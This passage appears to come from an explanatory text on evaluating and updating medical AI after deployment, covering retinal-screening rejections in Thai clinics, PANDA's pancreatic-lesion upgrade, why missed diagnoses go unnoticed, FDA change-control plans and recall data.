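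Abstention also burdens patients, as Google learned when it introduced an eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nurses had previously sent photographs to specialists and waited up to ten weeks for an answer, while the software could reply within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened.

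The software did not grade photographs below a certain quality, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. If a patient needs a usable photograph of each eye and rejections are independent, a 21% rejection rate would affect 38% of patients. Bad photographs probably cluster in the same patients and clinics, so the share would be lower.

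Under the original rules, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a journey and another day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs that looked readable to them, and some of them discouraged patients from taking part because they expected needless trips. A study that counted only the photographs the software graded would have missed these problems.

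Google then kept the same model but had specialists review the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This repair should work in any clinic that can send photographs to a specialist, whatever caused the bad image, but it uses the specialists' time that the software was supposed to save. Better lighting would save that time, but only in the clinics where it is installed.

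### PANDA and its upgrade

The clearest medical example of a data engine is PANDA, a model that looks for tumours and other lesions of the pancreas on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Radiologists have long considered finding them on such scans close to impossible. Cao, Xia and colleagues trained PANDA on 3,208 patients from one centre in Shanghai (*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 2023). On 5,337 patients from nine other centres, it found 93.3% of lesions and had a specificity of 98.8%.

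Those patients either had laboratory-confirmed lesions or had stayed healthy for two years, so they were easier to classify than typical hospital patients. Cao and colleagues therefore ran PANDA on the scans of 16,420 consecutive patients from December 2021, at the Shanghai hospital that had supplied the training data. This time it found 84.6% of lesions. Nearly all of the 28 lesions it missed were harmless cysts, most of them under a centimetre across. It also raised 156 false alarms. Specialists reviewed them and found that 80 were other abnormalities in or near the pancreas that a radiologist would want to know about.

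The team then built PANDA Plus in three steps:

1. They collected PANDA's missed lesions and false alarms from the original hospital, the other centres and the December patients.
2. They added cases of acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation that PANDA had not learned to recognise and that the December test had excluded.
3. They trained the existing model further on these scans and tested it on 4,110 patients from the first ten days of February 2022.

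The specificities in the table leave out alarms that pointed to other abnormalities in or near the pancreas.

| | PANDA, December 2021 | PANDA Plus, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,420 | 4,110 |
| With the main type of pancreatic cancer | 44 | 32 |
| With other lesions | 135 | 134 |
| Sensitivity, any lesion | 84.6% | Same as PANDA on these patients |
| Specificity, any lesion | 99.5% | 99.9% |
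| Specificity, main type of cancer | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Acute pancreatitis found | Excluded | 90.0% of 40 cases |

The two columns describe different kinds of patients. Lesions were almost four times as common in February, partly because the team now included acute pancreatitis, and a smaller share of patients had come for a routine check-up. It is fairer to compare the two models on the same February patients, where PANDA Plus raised over 80% fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. The absolute numbers are small, since PANDA Plus's specificity of 99.9% means about four false alarms among the 3,944 patients without a lesion, which suggests that the original model raised 20 or more.

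This is good evidence of a local repair. The second cohort came from the same hospital as the first, two months later, so it doesn't test whether the repair transfers to other hospitals. The nine outside centres don't test this either, because PANDA Plus had trained on some of their false alarms. That test would need data from a new hospital. Cao and colleagues also had no control model trained on the same number of ordinary scans.

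The study's summary reports a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for 20,530 patients, the two cohorts combined. The detailed results support the 99.9% specificity for detecting lesions only in the 4,110 patients in the upgraded model's test cohort. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a later review, repeats the claim for all 20,530 patients. It also notes that the test was retrospective and that none of the pancreatic imaging studies it examined had shown that such software leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

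PANDA may help find lesions that doctors miss. In December, it flagged 26 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit, eight of which doctors had since found on their own. The team invited the remaining patients for an MRI scan, but only one came during the pandemic. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm tumour from that patient.

If hospitals use PANDA to screen people without symptoms, small changes in specificity will greatly affect the share of alarms that are correct. Cao and colleagues expect 13 cases of the main cancer per 100,000 adults. If the model finds 11 of them and has a specificity of 99.9%, it also raises about 100 false alarms, so one alarm in ten is correct. At 99.8%, there are about 200 false alarms, and only one alarm in 19 is correct. In the December cohort, 56% of the cancer alarms were correct even before the team excluded other abnormalities, but the cancer was about 20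 times as common in that group, so the figure would be much too high for people without symptoms.

### Errors that take months to appear

In the hip study, researchers followed patients for at least six months to check for missed fractures, and PANDA's healthy patients needed two years of follow-up. The February patients had at most about eight months of follow-up when the team evaluated PANDA Plus. If both the doctors and the software had missed a small tumour, it might not have been found by then, and the study would have counted that patient as healthy. The true sensitivity could therefore be lower than reported.

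Hospitals also discover false alarms much more readily than missed diagnoses. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans that include ten cancers, and flags eight of the cancers and five healthy patients. Doctors examine all 13, so the hospital's records soon show eight correct alarms and five false ones. The two patients whose cancers were missed go home, and if their cancers appear a year later, somebody has to connect the diagnosis with the old scan. Without that link, a developer who retrained the software on the hospital's records would have five false alarms to learn from and no misses.

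PANDA's upgrade fits this pattern, sharply reducing false alarms without changing sensitivity. The team did look for missed lesions, but they knew of no December patient in whom PANDA had missed the main cancer, so they could learn little about the cases that matter most.

Oakden-Rayner notes that a hospital using such software often has no confirmed diagnosis for each scan, so auditors may have to rely on complaints and incident reports. It would be better to have experts reread a random sample of the scans the software cleared. But at a rate of two missed cancers in 987 cleared scans, a sample of 100 would include a missed cancer only about a fifth of the time. For rare diseases, it may be cheaper to search cancer registries for patients whose earlier scans the software had read.

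### Planning updates in advance

Regulators usually authorise a diagnostic model in a *locked* form, which gives the same output for the same scan until someone installs a new version. Locking lets a hospital rely on its audit of a model until the version changes, but it can also keep a known fault in use while a new version waits for review.

The FDA offers a way round this, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes future updates when it first applies for authorisation, and it can then release them without a new application as long as it keeps to the plan. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), asks for three things:

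- A description of the changes, specific enough for the agency to judge them.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn about the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

A plan could let the manufacturer of the hip-fracture model set a new threshold at each hospital. The protocol might require at least 100 local fractures, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a limit on false alarms, and the manufacturer could not release the update unless it met all three requirements. Training PANDA on its own false alarms could probably fit into a plan too. Adding detection of acute pancreatitis is less likely to fit, because updates must stay within the device's intended use and detecting another disease may go beyond it.

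A plan works best for failures that the manufacturer can foresee. Nobody on the hip team had listed Paget's disease as a subgroup before the audit, so a plan written then would not have included it. A general provision for retraining on newly found weak groups might cover it, if the FDA accepted something that broad. Because of hidden stratification, the plan's tests need pass marks for rare groups as well as for average accuracy.

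### Recalls and incident reports

Recall records give some idea of how often faults are found after a device goes on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement.

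The early recalls suggest that testing before sale misses problems that soon appear in ordinary use. But the 890 devices without a recall are not necessarily more reliable, because some may have few users and others may make errors that nobody has traced to the software. A recall can even be a good sign if it means that the manufacturer looked for faults and corrected them. The number of recalls also does not show whether the corrections worked. Researchers would need to compare error rates on similar patients before and after each correction.

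Reports of individual incidents can miss diagnostic failures. The FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but someone first has to notice that a device may have contributed. A scanner breakdown is obvious, but a tumour that software failed to mark looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, especially if the radiologist missed it too. The reports also omit how many scans the software read without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

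Suppose one hospital rereads old scans whenever it diagnoses a cancer and reports six misses in a year, while another never does and reports none. The first hospital is the safer place to use the software, even though it reported more misses. Developers can also study the actual failures described in its six reports. Oakden-Rayner recommends reporting errors even when staff caught them before they did any harm, since another hospital may not have the same safeguards.
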